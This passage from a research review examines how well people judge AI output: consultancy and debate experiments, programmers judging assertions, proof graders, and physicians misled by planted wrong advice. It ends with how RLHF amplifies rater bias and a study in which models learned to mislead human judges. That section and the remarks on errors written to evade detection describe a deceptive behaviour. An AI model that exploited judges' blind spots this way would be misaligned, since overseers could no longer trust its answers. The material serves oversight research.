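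Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but we would expect this narrow spread if the people who saw the answer were mostly following it. If so, their errors would fall on the same questions, and a majority vote could not remove them.

In the second wave of the experiment, 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, but they too became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. The guided group had done slightly worse than the unguided one in the first wave, at 72% against 74%, but this difference disappeared in the second. The bonus may have made people more careful, but the instructions had also changed and the second wave was smaller.

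### When people and a model beat both alone

An earlier experiment gave a more hopeful result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is better at a task than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get good answers with the model's help, and the experimenters check the answers using experts or an answer key.

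Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes per QuALITY question, which was not enough time to read the whole story. They could talk to the model however they liked.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
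|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did much better than either the model or people working alone. They said they cross-examined it by asking for single facts before asking for an answer, or by clearing the conversation and rephrasing the question to see whether its answers conflicted.

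The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who did better alone than the model did, because the design requires participants who need help. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, so they could find out which tactics worked, but this feedback isn't available when nobody knows the answer.

Participants were somewhat overconfident. On MMLU, access to the model raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, but they got only 75% of the questions right. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers, only 81% of those with the highest possible confidence, 99%, were correct. Participants also accepted some plausible but false claims that they had no way to check.

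### Answering if you know and deferring if you don't

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and compared conversation length with accuracy. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model found the same pattern. On QuALITY, there was no such relationship.

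Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have gained much of their advantage on MMLU by answering questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model, which requires no skill at judging the model's output.

A rough calculation shows how much the strategy could raise accuracy. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 43% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Working alone, they will be right about 57% of the time, as the participants were. Now suppose they accept the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions. Their accuracy rises to 43% + 57% × 0.57, or about 75.5%, close to the 75.4% that participants scored with the model.

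The close match is partly luck, because the model would probably do worse than usual on questions that people find hard, and participants could improve its answers by prompting it well. But the calculation shows that a team can beat both its members by 18 points even if the person never catches an error by questioning the model. The same calculation gives 72% for QuALITY, below the 76.8% that participants achieved. They may have gained the difference in other ways, for instance by asking the model for a quotation and then finding it in the story.

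But the correlation between long conversations and wrong answers does not show that people used this strategy, because harder questions both take longer and are more often answered wrong. If participants answered easy questions immediately and got 90% right, and a long cross-examination raised their accuracy on hard ones from 40% to 60%, long conversations would still go with lower accuracy even though they helped. The 399 conversations also came from only four people, so they are not independent observations. A better test would randomly assign limits on the number of messages and compare accuracy on the same questions.

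If people did rely on this strategy, it would stop working as models improved, because it depends on people having knowledge that the model lacks. Once the model has all of its judges' knowledge, they have nothing to add and can't detect its remaining errors.

Recchia and colleagues tried to remove that advantage in a preliminary experiment. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, from the same subjects as in their main experiment. Before getting any help, participants were right only 55% of the time. They could then question GPT-3.5 but could not look anything up. The model was right on 75% of the questions when asked directly. Participants who simply talked to it reached 69%, significantly worse than the model alone.

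Some participants caught the model's mistakes. In 72 cases, a participant chose the right answer although the model's original answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants judged what the model told them by drawing out contradictions, piecing the answer together from several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a competent liar, or against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other.

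### Explanations that convince people of wrong answers

A judge who can't check an answer directly might hope to check the reasoning behind it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking 80 crowdworkers to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Half of the claims were false, and their writers had designed them to fool people. One group saw only the claims. Three other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation of why the claim was true or false, or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

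ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often participants were right when that explanation was right and when it was wrong. We can calculate sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) from these averages if we count agreement with ChatGPT's verdict as acceptance. Both estimates are approximate because each group had 16 people.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
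|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |

Overall, people who read one explanation judged claims about as accurately as those who read the passages (74% against 73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw no evidence.

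Showing people both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims ChatGPT got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims it got right. People became less ready to accept ChatGPT's verdict, but d′ hardly changed, so they were about as poor as before at telling when it was right. At these rates, showing both sides would improve average accuracy only if the model were right less than 60% of the time.

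Recchia and colleagues saw something similar in their preliminary experiment when they showed half of the participants GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers. These participants moved less towards the model's original answer than the other half did, and they did better on the questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the model's 75%. But their probability estimates were worse than the other half's, because the model was usually right and they trusted it less.

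Later work broadly agrees with Si and colleagues about one-sided explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether correct or incorrect, while links to sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Self-contradiction was also the most common reason people gave for rightly rejecting an explanation in the experiment by Si and colleagues. As models contradict themselves less often, judges will lose one of their best clues that an answer is wrong.

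According to *Trusting the Tool*, however, earlier research found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku's rows and columns in a minute or two, but readers can't check a claim about surgery if they have to take every step of the explanation on trust. So whether an explanation helps may depend less on how well it is written than on whether the judge can check its steps.

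*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people over-rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Recchia and colleagues' participants gave an estimate first and still over-relied on the AI. But most knew little about the topics, so they had no firm opinion to weigh against the AI's.

People misled by an AI can recover if someone gives them the right evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could shift average belief substantially in both directions, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive. But a later correction undid the effect of the false arguments. Recchia and colleagues' participants had to find the correction themselves, with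 the AI's reasoning already in mind.

Replacing the human evaluator with an AI judge doesn't avoid this problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that a single false note from a supposed authority could overturn up to 40% of an AI judge's correct verdicts, even though the judge had gathered decisive evidence of its own.

### Simple deference as the standard to beat

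These results affect how researchers should test oversight methods. Many compare their method with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Experimenters usually make the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agrees is then right only 50% of the time, so a method can beat consultancy and still do worse than accepting the answer the model would have chosen itself.

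In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for, as GPT-4 did in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment. A judge who always agrees now scores as well as the model, and that score is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. Their version was milder than the one Roger described when coining the term in 2024, in which developers had also trained the model to convince its judges.

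Hiding the model's answer from judges may not remove the bias, because they can often guess it. Someone judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its goals knows what it will claim, and may be inclined to believe it because it is right about so much else. A debate judge who knows which side the model favours could be biased in the same way. Recchia and colleagues therefore suggest that some experiments should show judges the model's answer first, to test whether a method still works on people who already lean towards that answer.

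They write that their null results apply to the simple methods and settings they tested and "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested a list of suggested questions and a single pair of opposing arguments, but not a debate in which each side can answer the other. Their judges were lay people working on specialist questions, and the bias may be weaker where checking is easier, for example when the judges are experts.

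## Where judges err: programs, proofs, facts and medical diagnoses

Programmers, mathematicians and physicians can use their training to check an AI's answer, whereas a lay person reading a confident answer about surgery has little to check it against. In studies of these experts, the share of flawed work they accepted ranged from under a tenth to more than half. To interpret that range, we need to know how the researchers established the right answer, what the judges could see, and which errors they missed.

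### Programs

Running a program shows only whether it works on the inputs tested, so a reviewer reading the code has to think of the others. To make this easier, some researchers want AI models to write assertions as well as code. An assertion is a short check that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. A reviewer could then read a one-line assertion instead of fifty lines of code, but this helps only if they can tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one.

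In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers told participants to assume that each function worked and asked whether its assertion described it correctly. They counted an assertion as incorrect if it would raise an error on at least one correct result.

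The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about what they would have achieved by guessing at random. They were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. If we count "correct" as acceptance, they accepted 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.62, which means they were poor at telling the two apart, and a c of about −0.33, which means they were lenient.

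One of the functions returns the elements that two lists share, in order and without repeats. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1]. An incorrect assertion computed the expected result by keeping every value in the first list that also appears in the second. This gives [1, 1], so the assertion fails on the correct answer. It looks plausible because it sorts the values, checks both lists and counts occurrences.

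Ten more programmers talked through their reasoning. They often compared an assertion with the description one part at a time. This can miss an error like the one above, where each part matches something in the description but the parts are combined incorrectly.

Most of the assertions came with a plain-English comment. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, while others added a condition, left one out, or did both. Overall, comments didn't improve accuracy. Inaccurate comments cut the odds of a correct judgment by 42% compared with accurate ones, yet they raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment.

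A correct assertion may also check too little. For example, if a function tests whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold, an assertion that checks only the "yes" answers will never catch a wrong "no". Kaufman and colleagues asked participants to rate how completely each assertion described its function. The ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with the number of bugs the assertion could detect. They take this as a sign that programmers can tell stronger assertions from weaker ones, but a correlation that small indicates only a slight ability.

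The 49% figure is for plausible errors. The researchers used only functions for which a model had written a wrong assertion that was neither trivial nor just a syntax error. Half the assertions participants saw were wrong. Programmers would probably catch cruder errors more often. On the other hand, the functions were only a few lines long, and participants had nothing else to review.

In ordinary software work, people may not review the code at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed code changes, on GitHub. Most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. When people took part, they often instructed an agent without giving their own assessment. A missing review doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a project's owner can read a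 change and accept it without comment. But a developer who counts reviews as evidence of human oversight will overstate how much there is.

Data from one company give some reason to think that reviewers are not letting more defective AI-written code through. If they were, the developers who submitted it should have to repair it more often. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that developers opened a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after making an AI-labelled change than after making other changes. But they also opened more changes that added features, which suggests that they were simply busier. Adjusting for this reduced the difference to 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

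The study calls this result suggestive, because it couldn't determine whether a fix concerned the same code as the earlier change. It also followed each change for at most two weeks, and an error like the one in the list example could go unnoticed for much longer. The data are therefore evidence against a surge of obvious bugs, but they provide little evidence about subtle ones.

### Mathematical proofs

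A written proof is wrong if an essential step fails, and in principle a judge can check it without an experiment or outside record, but expert graders still disagree.

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 proofs that AI models had written for competition problems. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and the proof without the model's name. They worked from written guidelines on how many omissions and small mistakes a correct proof could contain, and they could abstain if a proof was too hard for them to judge.

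Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. Dekoninck and colleagues use this to estimate how often a single judge errs. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently with probability p:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives a p of about 5%. The estimate covers all proofs, but the errors probably fall mostly on the flawed ones. When the project's coordinator looked into disagreements, most involved a mistake in the proof that one judge had overlooked.

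Suppose every disagreement arose because one judge missed a flaw that the other caught. The judges marked 57% of the proofs as incorrect. If a judge misses the flaw in a share m of flawed proofs, two judges will disagree on a flawed proof with probability 2m(1 − m). They disagreed in 9.6% of cases, and solving 0.57 × 2m(1 − m) = 0.096 gives an m of about 9%. On this rough calculation, a judge who is wrong about 5% of all proofs accepts about 9% of the flawed ones.

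The assumption of independence matters even more. If one proof in twenty contained a flaw that every judge missed, the judges would all agree on those proofs and be wrong. They could then agree on 90.4% of all proofs even if each judge were wrong about 10% of the time, twice the published estimate. Disagreement between judges can expose an error that only one of them makes, but not the errors they share, which are the ones a model in training could benefit from most.

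The grading process may have led judges to make some of the same errors. After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving judges a list of possible problems in each proof, generated by OpenAI's o4-mini model. The judges said the lists made them faster and better at finding mistakes. The researchers checked whether judges then agreed with o4-mini's verdicts more often, and found no significant change. However, two judges who work from the same list may still both overlook a flaw that isn't on it.

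When a problem has a numerical answer, judges tempted to check only that answer can miss an invalid proof. When Dekoninck and colleagues also required a valid proof, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30%, while that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 8%. A judge who looked only at final answers would have accepted many invalid arguments from o3 and far fewer from Gemini.

Judges sometimes disagree because their standards differ, not because one of them overlooked something. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short calculus argument was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed over what a proof may leave out, and most of those who had accepted the argument still accepted it after learning why others rejected it. Grading guidelines can settle such differences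 in advance, though they can't ensure that a judge notices a mistake.

Formal proof checking removes much of the risk of overlooked steps. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies that each step follows from the earlier ones. But the program doesn't check whether the formal theorem means what its readers think it means. In Lean's standard library, for instance, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 when both are natural numbers. Someone who forgets these conventions may state a different theorem from the one they had in mind, and the program will accept a valid proof of it.

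A person therefore still has to read the formal statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof, so there is much less to read. But that person must compare a line of formal notation with a description in words, as the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study did, and those programmers missed half of the errors. Specialists in formal mathematics may well do better, but that needs testing.

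### Facts and reports without their sources

A judge needs a record, a source or an expert to check a factual claim, but often has only the AI's own prose. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who had only ChatGPT's explanation accepted more of its wrong verdicts than people who had Wikipedia passages. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people who worked alone and didn't have time to read a whole story answered fewer than half of the questions about it correctly.

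Someone reading an AI's report of its work also has to judge what the report leaves out. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied this with ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional programming or data science experience. An AI model had written and run code to analyse 27 weeks of sales data for an imaginary television company. For each of eight tasks, participants saw a description of the method and results, but not the code, and listed any shortcomings they noticed.

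The conditions favoured careful judging. Every task carried a highlighted note that the AI often made mistakes, and participants first had to restate the AI's method in their own words. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. The researchers had also corrected the descriptions by hand so that they matched what the code did.

No flaw was obvious to everyone, and the whole group missed some that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, the AI looked for the level of each sales driver, such as advertising, that would maximise sales. It considered only levels that the company had already tried, and nobody objected. Another task asked how prices between $800 and $1,200 would affect sales. The AI tested only $1,000, which five of the ten participants noticed.

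Participants pointed out faulty logic more often than missing steps. Most of them failed to notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, although people in marketing know that holidays affect sales. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis expects reviewers of AI-written programs to have the same trouble with a missing test or error handler. Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because the reader has to work out independently what a complete answer would contain.

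Virk and Liu then gave 18 new participants descriptions that split the AI's decisions into separate steps. On the pricing task, eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the problem, compared with four of the nine who also saw two alternatives to what the AI had done at each step. But on four of the eight tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. With nine people per version, these differences could easily be due to chance.

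The study can't provide an overall detection rate, because nobody had a complete list of the flaws. Virk and Liu counted only the flaws that they or the participants found, so the count leaves out any that everyone missed.

### Medical diagnoses

Physicians can form their own diagnosis from the evidence, which should help them recognise bad advice. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving them wrong recommendations.

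*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

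Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with the partly flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given sound recommendations and 76.1% in the group given the partly flawed set.

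These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the reasoning score on the flawed cases was about 23 points lower, and the first choice was right about 29 points less often. Even these differences understate the effect of reading bad advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

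But the comparison group had good advice, and no physicians worked without advice. Part of the gap may therefore come from good advice helping the comparison group rather than wrong advice misleading the other. A physician who missed a diagnosis after reading a wrong recommendation adds to the gap even if they would have missed it alone.

Other studies have compared bad advice with no advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that showed clinicians an AI model that supposedly detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but had really learned to predict the patient's age. Some clinicians accepted its diagnosis even though it highlighted the bones, which are irrelevant to pneumonia. Seeing a biased model of this kind lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. This is better evidence that wrong advice does harm, because the comparison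 is with their accuracy without AI.

Physicians can make the same mistake as an AI without deferring to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion from the AI gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases. When the AI ran in the background and physicians couldn't see its wrong suggestion, they still made the same mistake 40.4% of the time, presumably because the same features of the case misled both. The difference of 16.5 points wasn't statistically significant, with only about 50 consultations in each group.

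The largest effect comes from an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

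| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings otherwise | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists a good deal, but even the most experienced gave more wrong ratings than right ones after a wrong suggestion. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, also finds that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice. This evidence from physicians carries more weight here than Benk and Miller's claim that experts are as susceptible as novices, which was based on a word puzzle. Less experienced physicians may also have the most to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing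 Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved their diagnoses of rare blood diseases but not specialists' diagnoses, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

When an AI is usually right, deferring to it can do far more good than harm. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports on 1,300 assessments in which clinicians diagnosed an ear image, saw the AI's diagnosis and then made a final one. They corrected 384 errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's original diagnosis, so deference can't explain those changes.

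However, these clinicians weren't especially good at spotting the AI's mistakes. When they disagreed with the AI, they were right 96% of the time if they then accepted its recommendation, but only 32% of the time if they rejected it. Deferring to the AI did little harm mainly because it was so often correct.

A cardiology trial of AMIE, Google's medical AI, reports more success at catching errors. General cardiologists using AMIE found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that overseeing cardiologists usually identify such fabrications, and that cardiologists with the AI made fewer errors overall. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. The cardiologists identified the fabrications themselves, so the 6.5% excludes any they missed.

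Warnings may help physicians be more selective. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians, in which ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations again contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated each recommendation's reliability. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light can only warn of errors that the other models detect, so it might be much less useful against natural mistakes that all the models make.

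### Answer keys are human judgements too

All these rates depend on someone having established the right answer, and that person can be wrong. Kaufman and colleagues took their functions from HumanEval, a widely used OpenAI test set. They chose 29 functions, then discarded three because the original material was ambiguous. If they had kept those three, they might have marked some programmers wrong for a reasonable reading.

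Larger corrections followed in 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) presents a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch was counting errors in its own benchmark, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. Automatic checking did not catch these errors because the computer only compares a model's answer with the one the problem's author supplied.

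OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks in which automated tests decide whether a solution works. It examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, or 27.6% of the set. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these problems (about 82) had tests that reject correct solutions. They make up at least 16% of the whole set. The 59.4% figure can't be generalized to the whole set because OpenAI examined only problems that models often failed. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since it develops models that are scored on the benchmark.

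Errors in an answer key matter more as the people or models being tested improve. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong and a model gives the true answer 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 problems, the model will get about 47 wrong among the 950 whose listed answers are correct. It will also give the true answer to about 47 of the other 50 and be marked wrong each time. About half of its recorded failures would then come from errors in the key. The same arithmetic applies to human judges, so a study of very accurate judges needs a very accurate key.

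### Annotated errors in FindTheFlaws

A judge can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason, perhaps because a correct step looked odd. A study that records only "accept" or "reject" will count this as a success. The datasets in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) let researchers detect such cases. They contain long solutions to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. For each solution, experts have either confirmed that it is sound or marked where it goes wrong. Models made some of the errors naturally, and models or experts planted others.

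The researchers tested AI models on two tasks: deciding whether a solution, argument or sentence was correct, and describing the error if it wasn't. For several datasets, they also had human experts do the same. They scored the first task with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2A / (2A + B + C)

A is the number of correct items the judge accepts, B the number of flawed items accepted, and C the number of correct items rejected. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge who accepts everything can also score well if most items are correct, so the table gives the score for accepting everything as a comparison, calculated from the number of correct and flawed items in each set.

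| Material | Experts' F1 | F1 for accepting everything | Errors that experts described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.55 | 0.44 | 34% |
| Python programs | 0.98 | 0.67 | not measured |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.89 | 0.50 | 60% |
| Sentences about law | 0.91 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 0.92 | 0.63 | 87% |
| Sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 0.87 | 85% |

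Medicine has both the highest score for experts judging sentences (0.94, for surgery) and the lowest score of all (for exam answers). These scores are very weak evidence of whether exam questions are harder to judge than surgery, because the tasks also differed in other ways. The researchers had selected exam questions that were hard for AI models, and a single clinician judged each whole solution. For surgery, three clinicians judged individual sentences and the majority decided. The 0.94 is also less impressive than it looks, because accepting every sentence would have scored 0.87.

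Experts could often tell that something was wrong without finding the error. They did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning, where they described the recorded error in 26% of cases, compared with 40% for the best AI model. Recchia and colleagues reviewed common failures and found that both people and models frequently missed subtle errors in arguments with a correct conclusion. Judges who already agree with a conclusion may see little reason to check the steps, which fits the confirmation bias the researchers suspected in their lay participants.

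The 26% may be too low, though. The answer key for each argument was one expert's description of its fault, and an AI model decided whether a judge's description matched it. If an argument had two faults and the judge named the one missing from the key, the judge got no credit.

The datasets also show how hard it is to write a reliable answer key. Experts marked all 190 mathematics items and 212 of the 220 surgery items as unambiguous and ready to use, but only 222 of the 319 medical exam items and 120 of the 192 Lojban items. Recchia and colleagues tested the models only on items that passed.

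Planted errors may differ from those judges will face in future. The extended version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), suggests training models to write errors that escape detection. Such errors would resemble the output of an AI trying to deceive its judges, and the present rates may be too optimistic for that situation.

### Comparing the domains

| Domain | Typical error | Measured rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
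| Programs | Accepting a plausible but wrong assertion | 51% of wrong assertions accepted | Kaufman and colleagues |
| Proofs | Overlooking a flawed step | Judges disagreed on 9.6% of proofs | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| Factual claims | Believing a wrong explanation | Wrong on 65% of claims that ChatGPT got wrong | Si and colleagues |
| Data reports | Not noticing what is missing | 5 of 10 people missed that the AI had tested only one price | Virk and Liu |
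| Diagnosis from written cases | Following a wrong recommendation | 14.0 points below physicians with sound advice | *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* |
| Diagnosis from X-rays | Following a biased model | 11.3 points below clinicians' unaided accuracy | University of Michigan |
| Mammograms | Following a wrong rating | 54% to 80% of ratings wrong, depending on experience | Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* |
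| Arguments with a right conclusion | Not finding the faulty reasoning | 74% of recorded errors not described | Recchia and colleagues |

The table doesn't show that programmers are worse judges than mathematicians. Kaufman and colleagues chose assertions with plausible errors, while the mathematicians graded whatever the models produced and often had an official solution beside them. The mathematicians' figure is also a rate of disagreement, which leaves out every error that both judges made. The table also doesn't show that radiologists are more gullible than other physicians, because the radiologists' experiment began with ten correct suggestions in a row and measured exact ratings on a scale instead of overall diagnostic reasoning.

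Differences within a single study are much more reliable. The same programmers judged right and wrong assertions under the same conditions, and did far worse on the wrong ones. Several medical studies with different designs found that wrong advice lowers accuracy, and there is fairly good evidence that experience partly protects against this. The finding that people overlook omissions more often than explicit mistakes comes from a very small sample, but it is plausible for programs as well as reports.

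To find out whether one field is harder to judge than another, researchers would need to give experts in each field the same share of flawed items, the same time and the same access to sources. They would also have to match the errors for difficulty, which may be the hardest part because there is no obvious way to tell whether a gap in a proof is as subtle as a missed diagnosis.

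## What training on flawed judgements does, and how it can be corrected

Unlike the judges' verdicts in these studies, verdicts in RLHF change the model's later outputs. If judges tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the model learns to give that kind of answer more often, and an error that appeared in one answer in a hundred can become the usual result.

### How a small bias becomes common behaviour

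If raters are biased toward a certain kind of wrong answer, a reward model trained on their verdicts gives that kind a high score even on requests that no rater has seen. Training an AI system on those scores then makes it more likely to produce such answers.

The last step is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. The model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that 1% of the model's answers are wrong but score higher than every correct answer. The chance that a batch of 100 contains none of these answers is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In the other 63% of batches, the developer keeps a wrong answer.

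| Answers per batch | Chance that the best-rated answer is one of the misleading 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Someone who read 20 of the model's ordinary answers before selection would have an 82% chance of seeing none of these errors, so checking the model at that stage is of little use for predicting what selection will produce. The example assumes that the misleading answers score higher than even the best correct ones. If an outstanding correct answer would score higher still, selecting from a bigger batch might help, because the batch is also more likely to contain one.

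Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original. In the standard version, the ideal result of training is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / k)

Here k is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters pick a misleading answer over a correct one 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model will then score the misleading answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If k is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the misleading answer by about 58, so a model that gave it 1% of the time before training gives it 37% of the time afterwards. If k is 0.05, the model gives it 97% of the time.

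If the raters had picked the correct answer 60% of the time, the same training would have divided the odds of the misleading answer by 58, and that answer would almost have disappeared. Like the majority votes described earlier, training amplifies the judges' leaning, whether it is toward the right answer or the wrong one.

Reward models also make mistakes that people don't. If a model learned that some meaningless phrase earns a high score, the developers would probably notice. They would find it much harder to notice the model exploiting an error that the reward model learned from people, because they may make the same error when they check.

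### An experiment on misleading answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model more convincing to people without making it more accurate. They used two-choice questions from QuALITY, the reading test in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, and programming problems from APPS, with an average of 34 tests per problem. For both tasks, people judged a small language model's outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

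The 35 reading judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could refer to the story. The ten programming judges, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run it on their own tests.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's judgements of arguments about the stories and another on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This rule was meant to imitate the judges, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

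| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | Change in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
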